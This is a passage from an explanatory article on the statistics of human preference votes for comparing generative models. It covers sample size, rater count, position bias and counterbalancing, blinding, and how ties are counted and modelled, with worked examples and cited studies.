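With ρ = 0.3 and *c* = 1, this is about 1.5. If each prompt costs ten times as much as a vote, perhaps because an expert has to write it or the models produce long videos, it is nearly 5. A team that collects only one vote per prompt can't measure ρ or find out whether its raters agree. It can do both cheaply by asking a second person to judge a random subset of the pairs.

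### How many different people

If a paper reports "three raters per prompt", each prompt received three votes, but the study may have used three people in total or 150. If the same three people judged every prompt, adding prompts would give a more precise estimate of their preferences, but not of other people's.

Suppose that three people did all the judging in the invented study. Each cast 40 decisive votes, and they chose the new model 21, 25 and 29 times. The new model's win rates with the three raters are 52.5%, 62.5% and 72.5%, which average 62.5% and have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the raters are a random sample of possible raters, the standard error of the average is 10/√3, or 5.8 points. With only three people the standard deviation is very uncertain, so a 95% interval has to extend 4.3 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96, from about 38% to 87%. If fifteen people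 each cast 40 votes and differed just as much, the interval would run from about 57% to 68%.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect of ignoring this. They used datasets that recorded who gave each rating, again to compare models with human labels. In one, the same 123 people had rated all 350 conversations. When the researchers drew raters separately for each conversation, as if every rating came from a new person, a comparison with 5,000 ratings had a p-value of 0.019. When they kept each person's ratings together, the p-value rose to 0.045. In another dataset, raters had judged comments in batches of 20. Accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500 on several measures.

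These figures don't transfer directly to preference votes, but the cause is the same. People have stable tastes, so a rater who likes saturated colours will vote for them on every prompt. Three raters may be enough to notice that a model is broken, and a team can report what those three preferred. A claim about users in general needs more people, each judging fewer pairs.

### How weak typical studies were in 2019

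In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) examined whether published human studies were large enough. They looked at studies from EMNLP 2019, a major conference on language technology, in which people rated texts on a scale. These studies, from 41 papers, included 117 comparisons between a new model and the best baseline. People judged 100 items or fewer in 69% of these experiments and more than 200 in 18%. The most common design had three ratings per item. About a third of the experiments did not report the number of ratings per item, and 28% did not report the total number of raters.

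The researchers estimated power by simulation. In its simplest form, the method has four steps:

1. Assume a true difference, such as 65% of people preferring model B.
2. Have a computer draw a random set of votes from that assumption, of the size planned for the study.
3. Run the planned significance test on those votes.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and count how often the test finds a significant difference in the right direction. That share is the power.

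With a true win rate of 65%, a sample of 100 people has over 80% power and a sample of 25 only about 30%, which agrees with the formula above. Simulation also lets researchers add complications that the formula leaves out. For ratings on a scale, Card and colleagues let raters differ in how strongly they responded to the models and the gap between the models vary from item to item. They took realistic values for this variation from several large datasets with many ratings per item.

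In the more variable of their two settings, which was typical of most of those datasets, three raters judging 100 items gave adequate power only if the models differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5, which is a large gap between two competing models. Even in the less variable setting, detecting a difference of 0.05 took at least ten raters for 100 items.

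Card and colleagues recommended more raters per item, based on a simulation in which every rater judged every item. Three raters per item therefore meant three people in the whole study, and adding ratings per item also added people. Their result is better read as a warning against using too few raters overall than as a reason to collect ten votes on the same pair from a large pool. Read this way, it need not contradict Riley and colleagues.

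These results also cover only scale ratings from one year at one conference, so they don't give the power of a pairwise study today. But a team can use the same method by assuming a win rate, letting it vary between prompts and raters, and simulating the study it plans to run.

### Why a significant result can still mislead

A weak study usually misses a real difference. When it does find one, it is likely to exaggerate its size, because only an unusually lopsided set of votes can reach significance. Card and colleagues describe two ways a significant result can be wrong, using terms from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin. A *Type M* error gets the magnitude of the difference wrong, and a *Type S* error gets the sign wrong, so the result favours the worse model.

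With 50 decisive votes, a model needs at least 33 (66%) to win significantly. If the better model's true win rate is 55%, about 8% of such studies will find a significant difference. Those that favour the better model will all put its win rate at least 16 points above 50%, over three times the true margin of 5 points. About one significant result in 35 will favour the worse model, rising to about one in three if the true win rate is 51%.

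In an example by Card and colleagues, a new model is 2 percentage points more accurate than an old one, and the two are both right or both wrong on 90% of questions. A test of 500 questions has about 25% power, and significant results overstate the improvement by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 questions, power is nearly 80% and the factor falls to 1.1.

The errors do the most damage when researchers publish only their successes. Readers then see the exaggerated results and not the many studies that found nothing. If this happened often, small published studies would report larger differences than large studies. Card and colleagues found a slight tendency of this kind in their 117 comparisons, but it was not statistically significant.

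The invented team's 62.5% is probably an overestimate if the team would not have published a lower number. Because the study was small, a repeat would probably find a smaller margin, even if the new model really is better.

### How far apart real models are

Whether 100 votes are enough therefore depends on the margins that occur in practice. Lee measured them for 34 pairs of language models with at least 200 decisive votes each on Chatbot Arena, and for 15 pairs on MT-Bench, a fixed set of test prompts. The paper's abstract describes small margins as typical of most comparisons, but the median margin was 32 points on the Arena and 29 on MT-Bench. Detecting margins of these sizes at 90% power takes only 26 and 32 votes, respectively. Lee suggests that pairs with a clear winner were more likely to attract enough votes to enter the analysis.

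Close pairs need the most votes. Among pairs with a margin of 10 points or less, the median margin was 7.2 points on the Arena, which needs about 506 votes, and 3.7 points on MT-Bench, which needs about 1,878. These medians come from only six Arena pairs and three MT-Bench pairs, so they show that some comparisons need very many votes but are a poor guide to how common such comparisons are.

Lee also found that 14% of 5,016 comparisons of image generators, each on a single prompt, were close, as were 41% of 66 pairs of models that write code. Both figures may well be too low, because some of these comparisons had only ten decisive votes. With so few votes, two equally good models will appear more than 10 points from an even split about a third of the time.

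Lee also argues that carefully chosen prompts make differences easier to detect, since win rates vary less from prompt to prompt on MT-Bench. The evidence is mixed. In samples of equal size, differences were easier to detect on MT-Bench, but its median margin was smaller than the Arena's. The comparison of variances is also doubtful, because nearly every Arena prompt had a single vote. Each of those prompts could only have a win rate of 0% or 100%, so disagreement between people can't be distinguished from differences between prompts. A team can raise its margin by choosing prompts on which its model does well, but the result then applies only to similar prompts.

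In *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) are much more optimistic. They conclude that 50 articles are enough to tell which of two models people prefer. They hired professional proofreaders to rank three language models' summaries of news articles, using 100 articles from each of three collections, and then drew 1,000 smaller samples from each set of 100. They report that every sample of 50 articles favoured the same model as the full set.

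The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because the models in the summary study differed widely in quality. The study compared GPT-4 with two much weaker models, FlanT5 and StableLM, and those two with each other. Of the nine overall win rates, seven were 68% or higher, and five of those were 79%. By the formula, a true win rate of 79% requires about 23 votes, and one of 68% requires about 60. The other two win rates were 58% and 54%, which would require about 306 and 1,225 votes.

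The smaller samples also came from the same 100 articles as the full set, so the result from a sample of 50 will tend to agree with the full result. If a model's true win rate is 54%, about a quarter of studies with 50 *new* articles would put the other model ahead. The study supports using 50 articles to choose between models of clearly different quality, but not to confirm a small improvement.

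Researchers introducing a new model more often face the second task, since they usually compare it with the strongest baseline they can find. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, reports that the median human evaluation uses 100 texts and describes most such studies as too small to detect small differences. It also notes that good models may differ less often or more subtly, so studies need more votes as models improve. The survey cites a suggestion that an automated metric can be more reliable than people when there are too few votes.

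### Planning with a pilot

The number of votes needed depends on the margin, which isn't known in advance, so researchers often run a small trial first, called a *pilot*. Lee recommends collecting 30 to 100 decisive votes in the pilot, estimating the margin from them, and putting that estimate into the formula. In the paper's example, a model wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, so the estimated margin is 6 points and the formula gives about 731 votes for 90% power.

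That number is very imprecise, because with 28 wins in 50 votes, the 95% interval for the true win rate runs from about 41% to 70%. The team needs 66 votes if the true rate is 70%, but more than 6,500 if it is 52%. The interval also includes win rates below 50%, at which the new model is worse. The pilot can rule out a very large difference, but the team can't use it to decide whether to plan for a hundred votes or several thousand.

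Pilots that lead to a main study also tend to overestimate the win rate, for the same reason that small significant studies do. Suppose a team goes ahead only if its model wins at least 60% of the pilot votes, and uses the pilot's win rate to plan a main study with 80% power. It will never plan for more than 196 votes. If the true win rate is 55%, the team goes ahead only when the pilot overestimates it, and the main study needs 784 votes. With 196 votes or fewer, the study's power is at most 29%.

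A better starting point is the smallest difference that would matter. If a win rate of 55% would not persuade anyone to switch models, the team can plan the study to detect 60% and accept that it may miss a smaller difference. Card and colleagues advise calculating power for a range of possible differences and taking plausible values from earlier studies where they exist. Raters in those studies must have answered the same question, though. In Shaib's study, proofreaders preferred StableLM's summaries to GPT-4's 21% of the time overall, but 76% when asked which one best captured the main details.

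A pilot is still worth running because it shows whether raters understand the instructions, how long a vote takes and roughly how many votes will be ties. With at least two votes per prompt, it also gives a rough first estimate of ρ.

Power calculated after the main study from its observed win rate only restates the p-value, as Card and colleagues point out, so it can't replace planning. They also warn against adding votes until the result becomes significant, because a team that keeps adding them will eventually get a significant result even if the models are equal.

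The invented team could have calculated in advance how many votes it needed. Suppose it wants 80% power for a true win rate of 60%, expects a fifth of votes to be ties and assumes ρ is 0.3. With three votes per prompt, about 2.4 will be decisive and the design effect is again 1.42. The team then needs 196 × 1.42, or about 278 decisive votes, which means 348 votes on 116 prompts. With one vote per prompt, it needs 245 votes on 245 prompts. An image generator can produce the extra 129 pairs of images in minutes, so the second plan takes less work, and the team can divide the 245 votes among several dozen people.

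## Order, side and blinding

A study with many votes can still give the wrong result if one model's outputs always appear in the position raters favor. *Position bias* is a tendency to choose an output because of where or when it appears. When two images are side by side, raters may favor the left or the right. When outputs are presented one after another, as audio clips usually are, raters may favor the first (a *primacy effect*) or the last (a *recency effect*).

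If *P* is the probability that a rater chooses the left output, a simple model of the bias is

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *d* + *b*

Here *d* is the difference in quality between the left and right outputs, as the rater sees it, and *b* is the rater's bias toward the left side. Suppose that the invented team always showed its own model's images on the left, and that raters would choose the left one of two equally good images 55% of the time. Then *b* is log(55/45), or 0.20. The reported 62.5% has log-odds of 0.51, and subtracting *b* leaves 0.31 for *d*. Without the bias, the win rate would be about 57.7%.

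The side would then account for more than a third of the reported margin. If the two models were equally good, the new one would get 66 of the 120 decisive votes on average, and chance would produce a count at least as far from 66 as the actual 75 about 12% of the time, even if the votes were independent. The team couldn't check any of this because, with fixed placement, every vote for the new model is also a vote for the left side, so the data contain no information about *b*.

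### How side and order affect people

Marketing researchers described position bias in paired product tests as early as 1969, but few studies have measured it in people comparing the outputs of generative models, and the direction of the bias varies.

Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, searched four sets of crowdsourced comparisons for raters whose choices depended on which side an item appeared. They flagged 17 of 94 volunteers who had judged which of two photographed people was older, 36 of 340 people who had compared universities, and only 6 of 346 who had compared the difficulty of texts. Their method allows about one in ten flags to be false. Of the 36 flagged university raters, 12 always clicked the left side and 6 always clicked the right. The other 18 only leaned to one side, perhaps when a pair confused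 them or they were tired.

The fourth set concerned image quality. For one group of images, 13 raters clicked left 584 times and never clicked right. The researchers later found that the website had the left button selected by default, so raters could submit the page without making a choice.

Averages over all raters show smaller effects. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected human comparisons of chatbot responses. Raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, so the second won about 53% of the tasks that had a winner. This may not be position bias, because stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Raters also scored each response separately for helpfulness, and those scores favoured the second by a similar amount, which fits that explanation. But raters saw both responses while scoring, so position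 could have influenced the scores too. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), where the positions were random, people chose the second response almost exactly half the time.

Wu and Aji had every pair of answers judged in both orders, but their paper gives conflicting accounts of whether order affected the crowd raters. The introduction describes the crowd as almost unbiased, while the analysis reports a notable preference for the first answer. The expert raters leaned towards the second answer.

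Some of the larger effects occur when people see the options one after the other. In *First Is Best*, Carney and Banaji (2012) offered 207 people at a Boston train station a choice between two similar pieces of gum, placed on a clipboard in quick succession. People who had to choose within about a second took the first piece 62% of the time. Those who could think about it took the first 51% of the time, but that group had only about 100 people, so the 95% interval is roughly 41% to 61%, which is too wide to conclude that thinking removes the effect.

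Long texts can produce an order effect even when judges aren't rushed. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges picked the correct side of a debate 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The correct side spoke first in half the debates, so the first speaker won about 61% of decisions overall.

Recency effects occur too. *In the real world, people prefer their last whisky when tasting options* (Quigley-McBride, Franco and colleagues, 2018) covers 136 real tastings with seven whiskies each. People rated the last whisky highest and voted it their favourite more often, though a paired comparison has only two options. In *Human–AI collaboration*, people who had worked with two AI agents in turn tended to choose the first if they filled in a questionnaire before choosing, and the second if they chose straight away, so a team can't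 safely assume which position people will favour and correct for it.

Researchers have documented position bias far better in LLM judges than in people, but the LLM figures are a poor guide to human bias. Across 27 sets of comparisons in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), the share of choices that went to the first text ranged from 11% to 92%. *Ideation Arena* (2026) gave 11 LLM judges 500 pairs of research proposals in both orders. Ten of them gave the same verdict 71% to 93% of the time, and GPT-4o did so only 45% of the time. The models in *Fragile preferences* tended to favour the first of two good options and the last of two poor ones, so the direction of the bias can depend on quality. In *Automated Concept Discovery*, people split evenly, but all three LLM judges leaned towards the second response.

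### Ways of balancing the sides

The usual remedy is to randomise which model goes on the left for each pair. Over many pairs this comes out nearly even, but in a small study the split can be uneven. If the hypothetical team randomised once for each of its 50 prompts, one of the models would end up on the left at least 30 times in about one study out of five. This hardly matters if the bias is weak. If raters choose the left one of two equal images 55% of the time, a 30–20 split between two equal models gives the one shown more often on the left 51% of the votes. If they choose the left image 90% of the time, that model gets 58%.

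*Exact counterbalancing* removes this luck. The team puts its model on the left for 25 randomly chosen prompts and on the right for the other 25. Balancing the sides for each rater is better still, because a rater who always clicks left then gives each model the same number of votes. With three raters per prompt, the sides can't be even within a prompt, but the team can alternate between showing its model on the left to two raters and to one.

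Wu and Aji's design shows every pair in both orders, which also balances the sides within each prompt. Different raters can see the two orders, so that no one's second answer is influenced by remembering their first. Each pair needs at least two votes, so the same number of votes covers fewer prompts. For a small study, exact counterbalancing across prompts is normally enough.

Balancing stops the bias from favouring either model, but a vote cast because of the side still contains no information about quality. The table takes the 57.7% from the example as the win rate without bias and shows what a perfectly balanced study would find:

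| Left share for equal outputs | Win rate when on the left | Win rate when on the right | Overall win rate | Decisive votes for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57.7% | 57.7% | 57.7% | 331 |
| 55% | 62.5% | 52.7% | 57.6% | 338 |
| 70% | 76.1% | 36.9% | 56.5% | 466 |
| 90% | 92.5% | 13.2% | 52.8% | 2,479 |

Once the sides are balanced, a weak bias has almost no effect, but a strong one shrinks the margin from 7.7 points to 2.8. If raters always choose the left, both models get exactly 50% and the study looks like a tie. The last column assumes a test that ignores side. A test that accounts for side doesn't count the predictable difference between left and right as noise, so it would need only about 910 votes in the bottom row.

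### Finding the bias in the votes

Suppose that the invented team had in fact balanced the sides, and that its 120 decisive votes were as follows:

| Position of the new model | Votes for the new model | Votes for the baseline | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 42 | 18 | 70% |
| Right | 33 | 27 | 55% |

Raters chose the left image 42 + 27 = 69 times, or 57.5%. When each model appears equally often on each side, this share should be close to 50% however good the new model is, so a large departure suggests position bias. The win rates by side show whether this bias threatens the conclusion, and here the new model wins on both sides. In the formula, *d* is the average of the two log-odds and corresponds to a win rate of about 63%, so side explains almost none of the lead.

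A small study has little power to detect side bias this way. The 95% interval for the left share runs from about 49% to 66%, so these votes can't show whether there was any bias. Detecting a true left share of 55% takes 784 decisive votes, the same number as for a true win rate of 55%. A team should therefore balance the sides in advance rather than rely on detecting bias afterwards.

The check also depends on how often each model appeared on each side. *PerSo* (2026), a test of social intelligence in persuasion, randomised the order of two options, yet the correct answer came second in most of the items that its human raters saw. Raters who often chose the second option may have been right, and the paper warns against reading their choices as position bias. "Order was randomised" describes what the researchers intended, so readers also need the four counts in the table above, which show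 what happened and take up only two lines.

A simple cutoff on how often someone chooses the left option doesn't work well for judging individual raters. Xu and colleagues describe two people who each compared six pairs of texts and chose the left one every time. One agreed with the overall ranking on five of the six pairs and the other on three, and their method flagged only the second. A careful rater who sees six randomly placed pairs will choose the same side every time about 3% of the time, so a large crowd will include several such raters.

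*Swapped repeats* provide a more direct test. A rater sees a pair, and later sees it again with the sides exchanged. In the formula, the odds of choosing the left are e^(*d* + *b*) the first time and e^(−*d* + *b*) the second. If the two votes are otherwise independent, the number of pairs with two left choices divided by the number with two right choices should be about

e^(*d* + *b*) × e^(−*d* + *b*) = e^(2*b*)

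The quality difference cancels out. If raters chose left both times on 30 pairs and right both times on 20, *b* is half of log(30/20), or 0.20, which corresponds to the 55% bias in the example.

Both counts, one for each position, are necessary because raters who guess will also choose the same position twice on many pairs. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, had 75 crowd workers each judge 15 pairs of answers in both orders. On average, the workers chose the same position twice on 20% of pairs, counting only the more common position. Random clicking would give about 25% for each position. Without the figure for the other position, the 20% could reflect either bias or inconsistency.

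Repeating some pairs without swapping them helps to separate the effect of order from random inconsistency. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) did this with an automated scorer. The winner changed 1.4% of the time when the request was identical and almost 9% of the time when the order was swapped, so order caused most of the changes after a swap. A human study can do the same with a few dozen pairs if raters have enough time to forget their first answers.

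### Hiding which model made what

Counterbalancing can't correct for raters recognising a model, because its style, watermark or label stays with the output when the sides are swapped. Like the saturation in the earlier example, a preference for the source raises the favoured model's win rate on both sides.

Workers on a crowdsourcing platform owned by Yandex, a Russian search company, compared pages of search results from Google and Yandex without seeing the companies' names (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019, *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*). Some could still guess the source from fonts, spacing and background, and the researchers report that workers tended to favour Yandex. The researchers propose a statistical model in which each vote depends either on quality or on known irrelevant features, such as a page's design and the side it appeared on. But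 the model needs enough votes from each rater to estimate that person's habits.

Explicit hints can strongly influence people. Koo and colleagues falsely told raters that 85% of people preferred one answer in a pair, then showed the pair again with the claim attached to the other answer. Raters chose the supposedly popular answer both times on 47% of pairs, compared with about 25% expected from random choice. A label such as "ours" is a less blatant hint, but raters can still infer from it which answer the researchers hope for. Neutral labels also fail if each method keeps the same label throughout, since a rater who finds that "Method B" is usually sharper may stop looking closely.

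Authors who rate their own model know what they hope to find, and they often recognise its outputs. Ioannou and Maddock (2024) explain in *Evaluation in Neural Style Transfer* that "qualitative evaluation" in that field means the authors' own opinion of images shown side by side. Students from the same laboratory may know the model nearly as well, and they may want to please a supervisor. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), the first author and a volunteer were the two raters in a 30-pair comparison of formatted and plain answers. The study randomised the sides separately for each rater, so neither could tell from position which answer was formatted. But the formatting was visible and the author knew the hypothesis, so only the volunteer could be blind to the study's purpose.

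Outside raters are a safer choice, and researchers should report what the raters didn't know. The six raters in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) didn't know which model wrote an answer, which of two types that model belonged to, or which dataset the question came from. Each rater also saw the answers in a different order.

Researchers can remove some clues by cropping out watermarks and using the same file format and frame size for both models. *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that most video studies only rescale the clips or leave them as they are. Style is harder to hide. In the study of forum answers by Zhang and colleagues, students could usually tell the person's answer from the language model's without any label. But recognition doesn't necessarily decide the vote. When the researchers rewrote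 the model's answers to explain less, the rewritten answers won 67.4% of preference votes against real users' answers, even though raters still more often judged the real ones to be human. A team can ask raters at the end which outputs they think came from the new model. If they do no better than chance, the blinding probably worked. If they do better, they may have recognised the style or assumed that the better image was the new one.

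Fatigue worsens these biases because tired raters rely more on the side or a familiar look. It can also distort comparisons between baselines. If everyone judges the new model against baseline A first and baseline B last, the votes on B will contain more careless clicks and its result will move towards 50%. Shuffling the pairs separately for each rater spreads the careless votes evenly across baselines. Wu and Aji also limited each crowd worker to 20 comparisons and blocked answers for the first 20 seconds, which prevents rapid clicking but doesn't ensure that raters read the text. Comparing the share of votes for the left side and the time per vote between the first and second halves of each session will show whether raters began to vote carelessly.

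## Ties and claims that two models are equal

In the invented study, 30 of the 150 votes were ties. The team left them out and reported a win rate of 62.5%, but the same votes give three other figures:

| Counting rule | Calculation | New model | Expected if the models were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright wins | 75 / 150 | 50% | 40% |
| Ties split evenly | (75 + 15) / 150 | 60% | 50% |
| Ties dropped | 75 / 120 | 62.5% | 50% |
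| Preferred or tied | (75 + 30) / 150 | 70% | 60% |

The last column assumes that a fifth of votes would still be ties.

The share of outright wins measures how often raters actively preferred the new model. Here that share is 50%, which looks like a draw even though the model won 75 votes and lost only 45. Splitting the ties gives an average score in which a tie counts as half a win. Dropping the ties shows how often raters chose the new model when they had a preference, but hides how many had no preference.

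"Preferred or tied" measures how often the new model was judged at least as good as the baseline. It is the easiest figure to misread, because readers tend to compare it with 50%. Calculated the same way, the baseline's figure is (45 + 30) / 150, or 50%, so the two models' figures add up to 120%. If two identical models tied on 80% of votes, each would be "preferred or tied" 90% of the time.

Some papers subtract losses from wins. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared interactive pages with ordinary chat answers and reported "up to a 72% improvement in human preference". The interactive pages won on 84% of queries, lost on 12% and tied on 4%, and 84 minus 12 is 72. The invented team's result would be 20% by this rule.

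If a paper publishes the numbers of wins, losses and ties, readers can work out all of these figures. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), which includes a human study of 60 scenarios, leaves ties out of its win rate but reports the tie rate separately, which is nearly as useful.

### Half a win is not a vote

Splitting the ties in the invented study gives the new model 90 "wins" and the baseline 60. If a team tests these as 150 independent wins and losses, the p-value is 0.018. Testing only the 120 decisive votes gives 0.008. (Both figures ignore the correlation between votes on the same prompt.)

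The first test is wrong because it overstates how much ties vary. When two models are equal, the expected score is 0.5. A decisive vote scores 0 or 1, half a point from that value, while a tie scores 0.5 and adds no variance. If a share *t* of votes are ties, the variance of one vote is (1 − *t*)/4 rather than 1/4. With *t* = 0.2, the standard error of the split win rate is 3.7 percentage points instead of 4.1. With the correct standard error, splitting the ties and dropping them give the same test result.

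Splitting ties evenly and treating them as real votes distorts the p-value more when ties are common. Nishida's raters preferred DeltaStyle's main method to image warping on style by 43 votes to 13, with 64 ties. Splitting the ties gives 75 to 45, which would have a p-value of 0.008 if these were all real votes. Without the ties, the 43 to 13 result has a p-value below 0.0001.

An appendix to Lee's paper checks how the treatment of ties affects the number of votes a study needs. It looks at one of the closer comparisons on Chatbot Arena, at the 10th percentile of preference margins:

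| Treatment of ties | Margin | Votes needed according to Lee | Votes by Lee's own formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 13.3 points | 186 | 149 |
| Half a win each | 10.5 points | 300 | 239 |
| Counted against one model | 9.3 points | 385 | 304 |

The published numbers are about a quarter higher than the formula gives. The formula also treats half-wins as full votes, which is the error described above. If 21% of votes are ties, a study that needs 149 decisive votes needs about 189 votes in total, whether it drops the ties or splits them. Ties therefore increase the number of votes needed by about 27% in this case, not 60%. The third rule doesn't measure a preference margin, since it would make even two equal models look unequal.

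### Forcing a choice or offering a tie

If a study doesn't offer a tie option, raters who see no difference have to guess. If the 30 ties in the invented study had been guesses, the expected split would be 90 to 60, and this time all 150 votes would vary as much as the simple test assumes. The team would need about 25% more votes to get the same power as with a tie option.

Forced choice provides more evidence than allowing ties if undecided raters lean far enough one way, which in this example means choosing the new model more than about 56% of the time. A team can get the benefits of both methods by offering a tie and then asking raters who choose it which output they would pick if they had to.

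Forced choice also can't distinguish indifference from disagreement. A 75–75 split could come from raters who saw no difference or from two groups with strong, opposite tastes. With a tie option, the first case might produce 15 wins, 15 losses and 120 ties, and the second 70 wins, 70 losses and 10 ties. The distinction matters if the team wants to claim that the models are interchangeable.

A tie option gives lazy raters an easy way to finish, but without one they may click the same side every time, which is no better. Including a few pairs with an obvious difference helps in both cases, since a rater who calls those pairs ties or picks the worse output probably isn't trying.

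### What raters mean by a tie

A tie can mean that both outputs are good, that both are bad, or that the rater can't tell which is better. Chatbot Arena offered separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that of 1.8 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". A study with a single tie button would combine these groups, although a user would be happy with either answer in the first case and with neither in the second.

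Whether a vote is a tie may depend more on the prompt than on the models. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three sets of arena votes in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, and 30–40% of the votes were ties. They had GPT-4.1 label 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 37% more likely than average on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, where both models can give the same correct answer. The gap between the two models' ratings made little difference. Even among the tenth of votes with the widest gaps, ties were only 4% to 11% less likely.

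Lee found a stronger link between ties and close comparisons. The median tie rate was 11.4% across well-sampled Arena pairs and 21.1% among those with a margin of 10 points or less. The two analyses use different votes and different measures of closeness, so they don't directly contradict each other. But Tang's result is a good reason not to treat a high tie rate as proof that two models are equally capable, because a team can produce more ties by choosing easier prompts.

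Two models that often tie can still have lopsided results in the remaining votes. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found that versions of the same model tied on 44% of Arena votes, compared with 35% for unrelated models. Yet their decisive votes were more lopsided than the models' results against other opponents implied. The researchers measured this effect as a multiplier on the log-odds of a win, where 1 means no effect. It was 1.37 with ties dropped and 1.19 with ties split. The multiplier also depended on what counted as a tie. A statistical model that included ties gave 1.21 when "both are bad" votes were counted as ties and 1.43 when they were left out.

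### Raters with different thresholds

Raters also vary in how large a difference they need to see before they pick a winner. Suppose three people each judged all 50 pairs in the invented study and called 24, 4 and 2 ties. Dropping the ties leaves 26 votes from the first person and 46 and 48 from the others, so the first has little more than half as much influence on the win rate as either of the others. Splitting the ties gives all three equal weight but moves the first person's result closer to 50%.

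The tie rate can vary greatly with the judge and the instructions. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) used a collection of 13,952 comparisons in which people called ties 14% to 18% of the time, depending on which quality they were judging. The language model Mistral-7B called ties up to 92% of the time when prompted to reason step by step, but far less often when the prompt included examples. Tie rates from studies with different raters or instructions are therefore hard to compare.

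Thresholds can also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of unchanged models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Within votes from the same network address, it rose by 1.90 points a month, so the arrival of new voters doesn't fully explain the rise. The trend remained after the researchers adjusted for the measured features of prompts and for changes to the site. They conclude that people became harder to satisfy as better models appeared. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend.

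A change in the number of ties affects some counting rules much more than others. If raters in the invented study became stricter, and a fifth of each model's votes turned into "both are bad", the new count would be 60 wins, 36 losses and 54 ties. The win rate would stay at 62.5% with ties dropped, and fall from 60% to 58% with ties split evenly. Outright wins would fall from 50% to 40%. "Preferred or tied" would rise from 70% to 76%, although raters were less satisfied with both models.

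### Two models of ties

The rating formula that arenas use, called the *Bradley–Terry model*, has no place for ties. With π = e^r for the strength of a model rated *r*, the formula becomes π₁ / (π₁ + π₂). Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, describe two classic extensions. Davidson's model, from 1970, adds a term for ties to the denominator:

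*P*(first wins) = π₁ / (π₁ + π₂ + ν√(π₁π₂))

*P*(second wins) = π₂ / (π₁ + π₂ + ν√(π₁π₂))

*P*(tie) = ν√(π₁π₂) / (π₁ + π₂ + ν√(π₁π₂))

A larger ν means more ties, and ν = 0 gives the Bradley–Terry model. Dividing the first line by the second gives π₁/π₂, so the strength ratio in the invented study is 75/45, or about 1.67. Dividing the number of ties by the geometric mean of wins and losses gives ν = 30/√(75 × 45), or about 0.52. With that value, two equal models would tie on about 21% of votes.

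The Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, assumes that raters call a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold, log κ:

*P*(first wins) = π₁ / (π₁ + κπ₂)

*P*(second wins) = π₂ / (κπ₁ + π₂)

The remaining probability is the chance of a tie. In the invented study, the strength ratio and κ are both 1.53. They match only because the new model won exactly half of all votes.

The Davidson and Rao–Kupper models predict different results without a tie option. Davidson's model follows the *choice axiom*, by which removing one option leaves the odds between the others unchanged. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) points out that the Rao–Kupper model doesn't. Under Davidson's model, forced choice would give the new model 62.5% of votes, the same share as when ties are dropped. Under the Rao–Kupper model it would give about 60.4%, because that model assumes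 raters who call a tie have almost no preference. The invented study can't show which is right, since both models reproduce its three counts exactly.

With many models, researchers can test the fit. Ameli and colleagues found that, with a single tie parameter for all pairs, both versions had errors of more than 10% on Chatbot Arena's ties. Letting each model have its own tendency to produce ties reduced the errors about a hundredfold.

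Splitting ties and Davidson's model rank models in the same order when a study compares every pair equally often, as small studies usually do. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) notes that Davidson's model then gives the same order as two points for a win and one for a tie, which is equivalent to counting each tie as half a win. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) calls splitting ties a heuristic and prefers Davidson's model.

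### Ties when checking a metric against people

Ties also affect how well an automated metric appears to match human judgment. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) examined this in machine translation, where expert translators score each translation by its errors. In English–German, 53% of translation pairs had tied human scores, and in three-quarters of those ties neither translation had any errors.

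Researchers often use Kendall's τ to compare a metric's rankings with people's. It is a correlation based on how many pairs the two rank in the same order. Deutsch and colleagues give an example with six translations, four of which people scored as equally good. One metric reproduced all the ties and got one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another ranked all six without ties, so it got the six tied pairs wrong. Three versions of τ that translation competitions had used gave the second metric a perfect score of 1.0 and the first only 0.78, because they ignored pairs that people had scored as equal.

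The researchers propose a simpler measure:

accuracy = (pairs ranked correctly + ties predicted correctly) / all pairs

Many metrics almost never give two outputs exactly the same score, so the researchers also count differences below a threshold as ties, choosing the threshold that gives each metric its highest accuracy. The language-model metric GEMBA-GPT-4 ranked first of 18 under one version of τ, fifteenth under another and sixth under the new measure. The best metric reached 60.5% accuracy, while a dummy metric that scored every pair as a tie reached 53.4%. A threshold chosen on one dataset didn't always suit another, so it needs checking on each dataset.

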